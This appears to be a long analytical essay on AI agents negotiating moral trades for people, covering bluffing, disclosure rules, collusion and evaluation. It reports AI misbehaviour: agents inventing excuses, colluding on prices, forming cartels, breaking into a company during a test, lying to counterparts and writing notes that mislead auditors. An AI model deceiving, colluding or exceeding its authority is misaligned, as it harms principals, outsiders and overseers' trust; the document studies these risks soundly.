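A principal can also lie about the kind of reason they have. Suppose Paul says it would be wrong to refuse his mother's Sunday roast, so giving up meat altogether would be a loss of 9 to him. In fact, he has no moral feelings about the roast, and the loss would be 2. His lie raises the Nash donation to about 1.56 per cent, so Paul gains 10.5 instead of 7, and Vera gains only 1.31.

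Vera's agent could have haggled if Paul had asked for more money. An alleged duty to his mother is awkward to haggle over, because if Paul is sincere he might be offended and leave. His taking offence would prove little, since he has a good reason to act offended even if he is insincere. Vera's agent also can't check a moral conviction against a receipt or a market price. Eloquence is weak evidence too, because a language model can write a moving appeal in seconds. An agent might even invent such an objection without its principal's knowledge, much as one in Project Deal made up a house move to explain a late reply.

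Vera's agent could test Paul's objection by offering to respect it instead of paying him to overcome it. The agent could do this by letting Paul choose between two contracts.

| Contract | Paul's gain if he is pretending | Paul's gain if he is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| No meat at all, donation of 1.125% | 7 | 0 |
| No meat except at the Sunday roast, donation of 0.9% | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Paul chooses the second contract if he is sincere and the first if he is pretending. If he eats about the same amount of meat every day, Vera gains about 2.6 from the first contract and 2.4 from the second, so she doesn't need to know whether he is sincere. Offering both contracts works only if Paul believes that her agent will not improve the offer. His objection must also leave something to trade. If he said that he had a duty to eat meat every day, an exemption would leave Vera with nothing.

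Past conduct can also help. If Paul can show that he has gone to his mother's every Sunday for years, his story becomes more plausible, although he may go for other reasons. Records from before the negotiation are more convincing than anything he does once he knows that Vera's agent is looking. But if agents believed only people with long records, they would treat anyone whose values had changed recently as a liar. They would also have an incentive to collect a lot of private information about each other's principals.

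### Limits, approval and disclosure

Vera can prevent some of these failures by giving her agent less authority and less information. If she would donate up to 2 per cent but tells her agent that the limit is 1 per cent, it can't reveal the higher figure and would have to ask her before agreeing to more than 1 per cent. Software outside the model should enforce the limit, since the model might be persuaded to ignore an instruction. Checking with Vera takes time, and perhaps some deals would be lost. If Paul would accept nothing below 1.5 per cent, the agents might give up before anyone asked Vera.

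Her approval of the final deal protects her against an agent that gives in or follows its own morals, as long as she reads the terms carefully. It doesn't protect Paul unless she also sees what the agent told him. The agent could give her a short list of every claim it made about her values and plans, so she could correct mistakes before they became part of a deal. With that list, she also couldn't claim later that she hadn't known about a lie.

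Rules could also reasonably require agents to tell each other that they are AI systems, whether they can make a binding commitment, and whether a claim about a principal's values came from the principal or was a guess. Requiring them to reveal their limits would work badly, because an honest agent would give away its bargaining position, while a dishonest one could state a false limit that nobody could check. A mediator that collects both sides' limits in private prevents leaks, but it can't tell whether the limits are true.

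### Lawyers, brokers and bluffing

Human representatives must serve a client without cheating the other side, and Anthropic is apparently trying to learn from them. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate for people. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Colliander's summary, two people familiar with the plans said Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while keeping the outcome reasonable. The negotiations ranged from haggling over goods to asking for a better salary.

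One idea was for the user to sign a document, like a power of attorney, setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company was also considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, describes the aim as working out "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. A signed document would help to establish what Vera had authorised, but not what her agent owes to Paul.

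In Anthropic's Project Swap, half of the 201 participants' agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also told to help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, a sixth of the gain from upgrading Haiku to Opus. Some of the cooperative agents knowingly took books that their principals had ranked lower, so that nobody would be left without a book. Many people would be happy to do that for their colleagues, but an agent should ask its principal before giving up something the principal wants.

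An agent can be ruthless without bluffing, and people disagree about whether it may bluff. In a well-known 1968 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Albert Carr argued that business resembles poker, where everyone expects bluffs and a player who bluffs within the rules does nothing wrong. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to the other side, but under a comment on the rules, estimates of value and claims about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. On this view, an agent that refuses to bluff lets its principal down. For example, if Paul reports 4 instead of 8, Vera gains 2.25 by reporting honestly but would gain 3.25 by reporting 4 herself.

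The argument against bluffing is that moral trade differs from poker, where players know the rules and have chosen to play. Paul might reasonably take a statement about Vera's conscience at face value, especially from a model whose maker advertises its honesty. He also needs to trust her for years after the deal, which will be harder if he learns she lied to get it. Because a few models negotiate for many people, one model's reputation for bluffing would make it harder for all those people to convince anyone of their real values.

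Training an agent to be tough may also make it less honest. Li and Shi cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which Anthropic reports that training the previous version in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals. This is one company's experience with two models, and a better training method might avoid the problem.

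A workable rule would let an agent keep secrets but not invent facts. Vera's agent could open with an offer of 0.8 per cent and decline to say whether she would go higher. It should decline even when it has reached her limit, because otherwise declining would reveal that she would go higher. It should not falsely say that his diet means little to her, or that her conscience forbids a larger donation. She would lose little under this rule, because by making low offers and waiting, her agent could get most of what it could get by lying about her limit.

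Such a rule also needs someone to enforce it. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers note in the Project Swap report that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Both would mainly protect Vera. To protect Paul, the rules would also have to forbid lying to the other side. Penalties would have to fall on the company that supplies the agent or on the principal who told it to lie, because an AI agent, unlike a dishonest lawyer, has no livelihood that a bar association could take away.

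## Collusion and deals at outsiders' expense

Agents that are loyal to their principals and honest with each other can still do harm, because a deal may hurt people who have no part in the negotiation. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* defines collusion in the usual way, as coordination among competitors that benefits them and harms third parties. From inside a negotiation, this looks just like the cooperation that Vera and Paul want. The agents find out what the other side cares about, agree on terms that suit both, and look for ways to hold each other to them. It is collusion because it harms other people, whom the agents may never mention.

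The victims may be the principals. If Vera's and Paul's agents both earned a reward for every deal they closed, they might settle for a mediocre one and each describe it as the best available. If only her own agent were disloyal, Vera might catch it by comparing its account with that of Paul's agent, but here the two accounts would match. In other cases, the agents serve their principals well but harm customers or the public, as when sellers' agents keep prices high. Two people can also make an honest trade between their values that leaves somebody else worse off. Few would call that collusion, but the person who loses has just as much reason to object.

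There is little evidence so far of agents conspiring against the people they negotiate for. The closest case did not involve negotiation. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how OpenAI's agents shared techniques on an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity test and broke into another company, Hugging Face. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and was using models that refused fewer requests. The agents also shared a goal, so the incident does not show that agents representing people with opposed interests would collude.

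### Pricing experiments

Much more evidence exists on agents that collude against customers. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which three to eight agents competed to sell goods. All had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

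Anthropic does not report how many times it ran the experiment or how much more customers paid, so the experiment is better evidence that such collusion can happen than of how common or costly it is. Like good negotiators, the agents with a private channel saw a common interest, proposed terms and quickly reached agreement. They would have scored well on a test that measured only the sellers' joint gains.

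In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models can raise prices without communicating with each other. Two GPT-4 agents each set a price in each of 300 rounds, after seeing both sellers' past prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding, and the agents did not know that their rival was a program. Competition should have produced a price of 1.47, while a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. The agents charged about 1.69 when their instructions mentioned selling more by undercutting the rival. When the instructions instead repeated the importance of profit, the agents charged more and earned close to a monopolist's profit.

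To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the experiment to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so the aim of avoiding a price war was at least part of the cause. Agents could raise prices this way without the firms' owners intending it. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which charged an average of 1.79.

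Some conditions weakened collusion in later experiments. Keppo, Li and colleagues ran each market ten times for *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), using a small open model based on DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive price |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| One unable to see the other's past prices | 7% |
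| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Differences in goals and information helped customers, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. The effect of adding sellers is less certain, because Keppo and colleagues compared every price with the same competitive price, 1.47. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) calculated a competitive price of only 1.33 for a similar market with four sellers, so the figures for four and five sellers may understate the collusion. Anthropic's results with up to eight agents also suggest that a crowded market offers limited protection against collusion, at least when the agents can talk.

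Lee tested whether collusion survives when sellers use models from different companies. Four sellers ran on the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, in various combinations, for 200 rounds. Lee's index is 0 when sellers earn what they would under competition and 100 when they earn what a monopolist would. All-Claude markets scored 79, all-Gemini markets 72 and all-DeepSeek markets 24. All-GPT markets scored −15 because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

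Mixing models did not reliably help. A market with two Claude and two Gemini sellers scored 92, while one with a seller from each company scored 2. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the number of combinations Lee tested, and the overall difference between mixed and single-model markets was not significant either.

In four of the twenty Gemini markets, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition. This harmed both their customers and their principals, but the agents described it in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

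### When both sides use the same model

Vera and Paul may well end up with agents built on the same model, since a few companies supply most of the best models. This could make agreement easier. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), models generally closed more deals with opponents from the same series, although GPT-4o-mini was an exception. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) also found that two copies of a model had fewer disagreements than two different models. But agents might agree more often because they understand each other better or because they bargain less hard, and these results don't show which.

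Similar agents may also find it easier to trust each other. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was, as a percentage, then had them play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six models never cooperated at 0 per cent similarity and always did at 100, with most of the increase coming by 80 per cent. The models mostly reasoned from self-interest that if the other player would decide as they did, cheating would mean that both cheated. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated at any level of similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but not at all above that.

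Vera and Paul face a prisoner's dilemma too, but this kind of trust helps only with promises that the agents themselves carry out, such as sending Vera's donation. Paul's agent cannot stop him from eating a burger. The same reasoning could sustain a cartel, because a seller that expects its rivals to copy any price cut has no reason to make one. The trust may also be misplaced. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so an agent could perhaps win concessions by falsely claiming to be like its opponent.

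Agents might also favour their own kind. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found that telling models they were playing against themselves significantly changed how much they cooperated. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether models look after each other while working on tasks. In one setting, an agent had just enough places in a computing queue to finish its jobs by a deadline. A second agent then arrived and could not start any of its own jobs. Some agents gave up places. Across all the settings, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards models from their own family, while Grok 4.3 was less considerate towards models from its own.

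An agent this considerate could be a weak advocate, since the places it gives up belong to its principal. But Cassel and colleagues note that nobody has established a link between such behaviour and collusion. The effect may also shrink when the agent loses something by showing favouritism. In the experiments in Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), a group label alone had a large effect only when the agent lost nothing by giving points away. Whether the agent had seen members of its group favour each other mattered more than the label.

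In a direct test of negotiation, pairs of different models did better than pairs of the same model. In the game, described in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents needed materials such as wood and stone for private projects. They exchanged messages, then placed orders at the same time, and neither got anything if their combined orders exceeded the supply. When the agents' goals conflicted sharply, pairs combining GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 79.8 per cent of the best possible total, compared with 68.2 per cent for pairs of GPT-5 mini and 63.7 per cent for pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

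The mixed pair found the best plan in 34.4 per cent of rounds, compared with 38.4 for two copies of GPT-5 mini. But its orders exceeded the supply in only 10.6 per cent of rounds, compared with 22.7 for GPT-5 mini and 30 for Claude. The advantage shrank when the agents' goals were more compatible, and one mixed pair then did worse than two copies of its stronger model.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether an agent argues less hard for its principal against a copy of itself in a trade between moral values. There is better evidence that copies make the same choices. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) used a game in which a player should be unpredictable. In almost every case, two separate copies that were given the same prompt and reasoned before answering made the same choice at least 83 per cent of the time. With perfect play in that role, they would have matched half the time. An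 opponent could therefore learn a lot about Vera's agent by running a copy of it. Giving the models a tool for choosing at random made several of them much less predictable.

Copies can also miss the same problem. If Vera's mandate says only "vegetarian" and both agents assume that this allows fish, neither will raise the question, and nobody will notice the mistake until Paul orders salmon. A different model might have read the word differently and asked, but it might also have made the same mistake, because models from different companies often do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar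 errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

### A trade that costs someone else

Suppose Nora runs a nature trust and Karim chairs a council that controls a common. Nora wants the council to close the common to livestock so that rare birds return. Karim thinks birds hardly matter, but wants money for a children's clinic. Their agents agree that the council will close the common and the trust will pay for a nurse. Nobody has asked the thirty families who graze goats there.

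| | Nora | Karim | Grazing families |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common closes | +7 | −2 | −10 |
| The trust pays for a nurse | −4 | +5 | 0 |
| Result | +3 | +3 | −10 |

Both parties gain from the deal, but at least one outsider is worse off, and a test that counts only the parties' gains misses that harm. The three results can't simply be added up because they have no common scale.

Requiring that nobody lose anything is very strict, because it rules out a deal if even one person loses a short cut. A more lenient test asks whether the people who gain could compensate the people who lose. Suppose each point is worth £1,000 to whoever gains or loses it. Nora and Karim would pay at most £6,000 between them to save the deal, and the families would need £10,000, so the deal fails this test too. If the families lost only 4 points, Nora and Karim could pay £2,000 each and still gain. Money puts gains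 and losses on a common scale, but it gives more weight to people who can afford to pay, and some families might refuse any price for land their grandparents used.

Agents that had asked the families might have found a better deal. If the goats avoid the marshy third of the common, for example, closing only that part might be worth 4 to Nora and −1 to Karim, and the trust could pay half as much. Nora would then gain 2, Karim would gain 1.5, and the families would lose nothing. But agents looking for the Nash bargaining solution between Nora and Karim would prefer the original deal, because the product of their gains is larger (3 × 3 rather than 2 × 1.5). Better negotiators would only find deals like the original one faster, unless their mandates protected outsiders.

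Nearly everyone would count the loss of grazing as harm. It is harder to say whether the trade harms a farmer ten miles away who never uses the common but thinks it wrong to give land to birds while people go hungry. Almost every moral trade has someone who disapproves of it. If disapproval counted as a loss, a single partisan who thought it shameful to call off a political fight could have blocked all of Repledge's matched donations.

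Nora's 7 points come from a moral view about what other people do with land she doesn't own. If her approval counts as a gain, it seems arbitrary to ignore the farmer's disapproval and count only losses of health, income or rights.

A defender of the trade can reply that Nora isn't forcing anyone, since she is paying the council for something it has the right to decide and the farmer is free to make a counter-offer. This reply depends on who holds which rights at the start, which Krier argues society must settle before the agents bargain. The freedom to make a counter-offer also doesn't help a farmer without money, or animals and future generations, who can't bargain at all. And the reply seems wrong if the common contains a burial ground, because few people would dismiss the families' objection even though it would be entirely moral or religious.

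An AI agent should not settle this dispute by itself. If a deal takes away something that outsiders use or have a claim to, the agent could stop and renegotiate. It could report other moral objections to its principal before ratification. Karim should know that the farmer disapproves, though he might still go ahead.

### Safeguards

Records of negotiations would expose the crudest collusion. Anyone reading the private channel in Anthropic's experiment, for example, would have seen the price floors. Sellers that only watch each other's prices leave no such messages, and their own notes can mislead an auditor. In Lee's markets, Claude and Gemini mentioned cooperating or coordinating in about half of their notes, and GPT did so in 0.5 per cent. An auditor who searched for those words would have missed the GPT markets, where customers faced the highest average price. Auditors therefore need to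 examine results as well as what the agents write. For a deal like Nora and Karim's, the record could list everyone who uses the common, so that a reviewer could see who was left out.

Vera and Paul have some reason to choose agents from separate providers, because mixed pairs did well in the game by Yao and colleagues. But using separate providers does much less to protect outsiders. Some of Lee's mixed markets were highly collusive, and two unrelated models can both fail to account for the grazing families if neither mandate mentions them.

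Telling agents not to collude has produced conflicting results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to such an instruction. Lee describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it between pairs of sellers, but outside enforcement did. Training also affects collusion. Anderson recounts that Claude formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition until Anthropic dropped the business training that had also made it less honest.

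Review by affected groups works best when the group is small and easy to find. Thirty families can attend a meeting, but a shop's customers can't review every price. A veto would protect the families but also let them demand most of Nora's and Karim's gains in return for consent. That problem would be smaller if the families instead had a right to advance notice and a hearing, and an independent person decided whether the deal could go ahead. An AI agent could represent the families cheaply, but they would first have to give it a mandate, which involves the same difficulties of eliciting values.

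Competition law already forbids cartels, but Ghaemi points out that enforcement usually requires evidence of intent and agreement. The price floors in Anthropic's experiment would supply evidence of an agreement, but agents that separately learn to avoid price wars would not. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, which harmed buyers without any agreement. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice as saying in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so officials may not accept this as an excuse.

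Based on their results, Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could also restrict the exchange of data between competitors. Deciding whom to punish would be harder. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices, but DeepSeek, which charged slightly less, made the most profit. Penalizing only the seller that led prices up would miss the one that benefited most.

Competition law would not help the grazing families, who are neither customers nor competitors, so they would have to rely on whatever rights they have over the land. Competition law might also obstruct agreements that many people would welcome. Suppose agents for two supermarkets agree that both will stop selling eggs from caged hens, which neither would do alone for fear of losing customers. The hens are better off, but shoppers pay more and have less choice, and a regulator might reasonably suspect a cartel.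 The supermarkets would be wise to consult the regulator before letting their agents sign.

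## How to measure whether a value trade succeeded

Suppose the agents for Vera and Paul agree that he will give up meat for eight months of the year and she will donate two thirds of 1 per cent of her income. Both gain and may be pleased with their agents, but each would gain 50 per cent more if he gave up meat all year and she donated 1 per cent. A researcher who counted agreements would call the first deal a success, even though it is mediocre compared with the best available deals.

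The table shows scores for that deal and four others, using the values from the earlier example and assuming that eight months without meat matters two thirds as much to each person as a whole year.

| Deal | Vera's gain | Paul's gain | Total gain | Nash product | Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months without meat, 0.67% donation | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | No |
| A year without meat, 0.25% donation | 5.25 | 0 | 5.25 | 0 | Yes |
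| A year without meat, 1% donation | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | Yes |
| A year without meat, 2% donation | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 | Yes |
| A year without meat, 3% donation | −3 | 22 | 19 | −66 | Yes |

### What the usual scores miss

All five deals count as agreements, including the last, which has the highest total but leaves Vera worse off. Researchers can exclude deals that leave someone worse off and divide each remaining deal's total by the largest of those totals, but a 2 per cent donation then scores 100 per cent even though Vera gains nothing. This measure has the same problem in negotiations over money. In the house sale studied in *LLM Rationalis?*, the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, so any price in that range produced the full joint gain of $10,000. People typically settled at $230,000, which split the gain equally, while two of the four models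 typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole gain.

Four of the five deals in the table are Pareto-efficient, so efficiency doesn't show that both sides gained either. A yes-or-no test of efficiency also counts a nearly efficient deal as a failure. Measuring the distance to the nearest efficient deal avoids this, but it combines Vera's points with Paul's, which have no common scale. It is safer to compare a deal with the efficient one that divides the gains in the same proportion. The eight-month deal is therefore compared with the year without meat and a 1 per cent donation, and each side got two thirds of the gain it would have had from that deal. Rescaling either person's points doesn't change this fraction.

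The Nash product favours deals that give something to both sides. Dividing it by the largest possible product, 18.375, gives a score that doesn't depend on either person's units. The 1 per cent donation scores 98 per cent and the eight-month deal scores 44 per cent. But a deal with losses of 3 and 6 would also score 98 per cent, because the two losses multiply to 18, so researchers must first exclude deals that harm either side. As with the Nash solution, researchers can calculate the score only if they know how strongly both people feel.

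A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents reached agreement 96.2 per cent of the time, but only 0.7 per cent of their deals were Pareto-efficient. On one issue both sides wanted the same thing, yet 76.6 per cent of the deals did not include it. The average deal lost 20.5 per cent of the available joint value, only slightly less than the loss of about 24 per cent expected from picking at random among the packages both sides would accept.

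### Cases where the right answer is no deal

Suppose a test has 200 cases, and a trade that would benefit both people exists in exactly half of them. Assume that whenever such a trade exists and the agents agree on a trade, it benefits both people.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when a good trade existed (100 cases) | 95 | 70 |
| Agreed when none existed (100 cases) | 80 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 87.5% | 40% |
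| Share of deals that benefit both sides | 54% | 87.5% |

Agent A looks much better than agent B if researchers only count agreements, but it makes 70 more bad deals and 25 more good ones. A is the better agent only if the benefit of a good deal is more than 2.8 times the harm of a bad one. If principals could always spot a bad deal, they might still prefer A because they could keep its 95 good deals, though they would have to read and reject 80 bad ones.

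Good trades are probably much rarer among real strangers than in this test. If only 5 pairs in 100 had a good trade available, about 6 per cent of A's deals and 27 per cent of B's would benefit both sides.

Many models agree to deals when they shouldn't. *PieArena* ran a case with no possible deal six times with each of 232 models, and only 149 walked away every time. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports how often agents agree in impossible cases separately from their performance in possible ones. In its price negotiations, leading models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much they gained.

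A test with too many impossible cases would reward agents for never conceding. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a simple program that never concedes succeeded in 13 per cent of cases, mostly ones where walking away was correct. Another program gained an average of 70 per cent of what was available. When the researchers added one sentence in which it stated its limit, every agreement landed exactly on that limit and its principal gained nothing.

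### Satisfaction and approval

People should be pleased with a good trade, but they may be equally pleased with a worse one. In Project Deal, the office market where Claude agents traded employees' belongings, Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals averaged 4.05 for the stronger model, Opus, and 4.06 for the weaker one, Haiku. Yet Opus got better prices as both seller and buyer. For example, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku sold the same ruby for $35. People were 0.22 points more satisfied with Opus's deals on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

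The participants may have been right about fairness, since a seller who would have taken $30 for the ruby might reasonably think $35 fair. An average near 4 can also hide strong feelings, because equal numbers of 1s and 7s would produce it. The sample was small and unusual, with 69 volunteers who all worked for the company that makes the models. Of these, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. Only 28 had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other.

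A poor result would be even easier to miss in a moral trade, because there are no market prices to compare it with. Vera might be content to donate 1.5 per cent and never learn that Paul would have accepted 0.25 per cent.

Ratification is a better test of whether a moral trade took place, because each principal judges the deal by her own values. It also catches mistakes in the mandate, which scores calculated from the mandate cannot. But a principal may approve a deal because she trusts her agent, or because the agent has changed her mind. Researchers could check how carefully participants read by including a few deals that break limits the participants have already set. If many participants approved those deals, their approval of the others would be weaker evidence of successful trades.

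### How well AI judges agree with people

Having people assess thousands of deals is expensive, so researchers often use language models instead. On short moral questions, models agree fairly well with the majority of people. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used 500 cases, some of them about whether an excuse for neglecting a duty was reasonable. Three people judged each case, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority 88 to 89 per cent of the time.

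The models' reasons matched people's less well. In one set of cases, people and models chose which principles, such as harm, dishonesty or disrespect, made an act wrong. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. The overlap averaged 0.42 for two people, 0.69 for two of the leading models and 0.35 for a person and a model. This could matter in a new case, because a judge that objects to broken promises for being disrespectful might not object to one that is broken politely.

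Comparing a model with the majority also ignores how divided people are. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gave a model each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with people's. If 60 of 100 people accept a deal and a model accepts it every time, the model agrees with the majority but overstates acceptance by 40 percentage points.

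AI judges have a more mixed record on negotiations. For *PieArena*, two people and eight models scored 96 transcripts for lies and for how suitable each negotiator seemed for repeat business. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), three legal experts and three models judged how satisfied the parties were in 50 simulated disputes. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

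| What they judged | People with each other | AI judges with people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lies (*PieArena*) | 0.64 | 0.21–0.76 |
| Reputation (*PieArena*) | 0.76 | 0.54–0.73 |
| Satisfaction (mediation study) | 0.34 | 0.23–0.36 |

The first two rows are correlations and the last uses Cohen's kappa, so they aren't directly comparable. The choice of judge made a big difference. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the better judges of reputation (0.69) but a poor judge of lies (0.25). *PieArena* used the best judge for each task, but chose them with the same 96 transcripts, so the judges may do slightly worse on new ones. Some judges favoured models from their own company, but removing those scores hardly changed the rankings.

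Even the legal experts could not agree on who was satisfied. They agreed more on whether the parties had reached a consensus (0.53). In a real moral trade, researchers can ask the parties whether they are satisfied.

Some researchers are more optimistic. *Everyone is unique* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with five people who rated 200 debt-collection dialogues, and concluded that a model with a careful scoring guide could reliably stand in for human judges. Nearly 73 per cent of the model's scores were within one standard deviation of the human ones, but more than a quarter were not. A good exchange of moral commitments is also harder to recognise than a pleasant conversation about a debt.

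Using several AI judges may not help, because they can share the same errors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models scored legal reasoning about human rights cases. The models' agreement on how comprehensive the reasoning was reached 0.41, compared with 0.09 among the human annotators. But each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). That average is itself unreliable, because the annotators disagreed so much.

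The scoring guide can also build in moral leanings. Anantaprayoon and colleagues told their judge to "reward synthesis, not balance-by-compromise". Under that guide, an honest swap in which each side gives something up could score lower than a vague plan presented as satisfying everyone. AI judges are safer for factual questions, such as whether a donation exceeds Vera's limit, as long as people check a sample of the results.

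### A study with real moral trades

In a good study, researchers would recruit people who really disagree, such as vegetarians and meat-eaters or supporters of opposing campaigns, and interview them about their priorities and what they would refuse to do at any price. The trades should be small and easy to check. For example, one person might skip meat for a month while another redirected £50 or volunteered for an afternoon.

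The researchers also need to know which pairs have a trade to make, which they can't decide in advance as they can in a game. They could ask Paul for the smallest donation that would persuade him to give up meat for a month, then draw an amount at random. If the amount was at least his minimum, the exchange would go ahead and the study would donate that amount. Exaggerating his minimum could not increase the donation, but it could make him miss an exchange he wanted. The researchers could use a similar draw to find Vera's maximum. The agents would not see either answer. To get enough cases with no good trade, the researchers could limit some pairs to acts that neither side wants from the other.

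Each pair would then receive proposals from several sources:

- two AI agents, one for each person
- two human negotiators with the same mandates and the same time limit
- an AI mediator that sees both mandates
- a simple program that picks the package with the highest Nash product from a fixed list, using the priorities people stated.

"No deal" would always be an option. If the simple program did as well as the agents, the agents' conversation would have added nothing. The human negotiators would show what score is realistic. In one of *PieArena*'s job negotiations, 23 pairs of business students averaged 87 per cent of the largest possible joint gain, which might look like a failure without a human comparison. Pairs of GPT-5 agents averaged 96 per cent.

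The principals would see all the proposals in random order and in the same plain format, without being told who wrote them. They would say which ones they preferred to no deal, then rank them. If there were any deals that both approved, the researchers would pick one of those at random and might put it into effect, so carelessly approving a bad deal could have consequences. The principals would judge the deal again after one month and after six months.

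The study would have to be much larger than Project Deal. Suppose both principals approve half the deals from one method and 70 per cent from another. If different pairs tested each method, the researchers would need about 93 pairs per method for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the second method's approval rate were 60 per cent, they would need about 390 pairs per method. They would need fewer if every pair saw the proposals from all the methods.

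The researchers would also want to know why deals failed. Zhang and colleagues know the hidden limits of their simulated negotiator, so they can repeat a negotiation after telling the agent what those limits are. Any improvement means the agent had guessed them badly, and any remaining shortfall from the best strategy means it failed to use what it knew. In a study of moral trade, the researchers could repeat some negotiations after the principals had corrected their mandates. A large rise in approval would suggest that the original interviews were at fault rather than the bargaining.

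### Scores to report separately

The main result would be whether both principals approve the deal. A deal they both approve can still do damage, so the study should also report several other results.

| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Prohibitions broken | Compare every offer and final deal with the list each principal made beforehand |
| False statements about values | Show each principal everything their agent claimed about them |
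| Changes in the principals' views | Repeat the interview, and compare the changes with those of people who did not negotiate |
| Harm to outsiders | Ask people the deal affects, and record material losses separately from moral objections |
| Promises kept | Check receipts and food diaries, with some unannounced checks |

Researchers need to define false statements with moral trade in mind. The judge in *PieArena* counted invented facts and false claims about limits as false statements, but not opinions or preferences unless they included a false rule or number. It would probably not count an agent's false claim that Vera hardly cares about animals. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) has a more useful category, "preference hardening", for agents that present a soft preference as an absolute limit. An example would be Vera's agent saying she can't donate more than 1 per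 cent when she would just rather not.

A test that scored only the results could reward lying. Across *PieArena*'s negotiations with several issues, negotiators who lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the joint gain. Such a test would also miss differences in honesty. In the contests between models, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast took similar shares on average (54.7 and 55.3 per cent), but Gemini told about 40 lies per 100 messages and Grok about 18.

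A single total would hide such differences. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for every approved deal and loses 1 for every broken prohibition. An agent with 80 approved deals and 10 broken prohibitions scores 70, the same as one with 70 approved deals and no broken prohibitions. Vera would want to know which kind of agent she was hiring. A heavier penalty would not solve the problem, as with Vera's steak.

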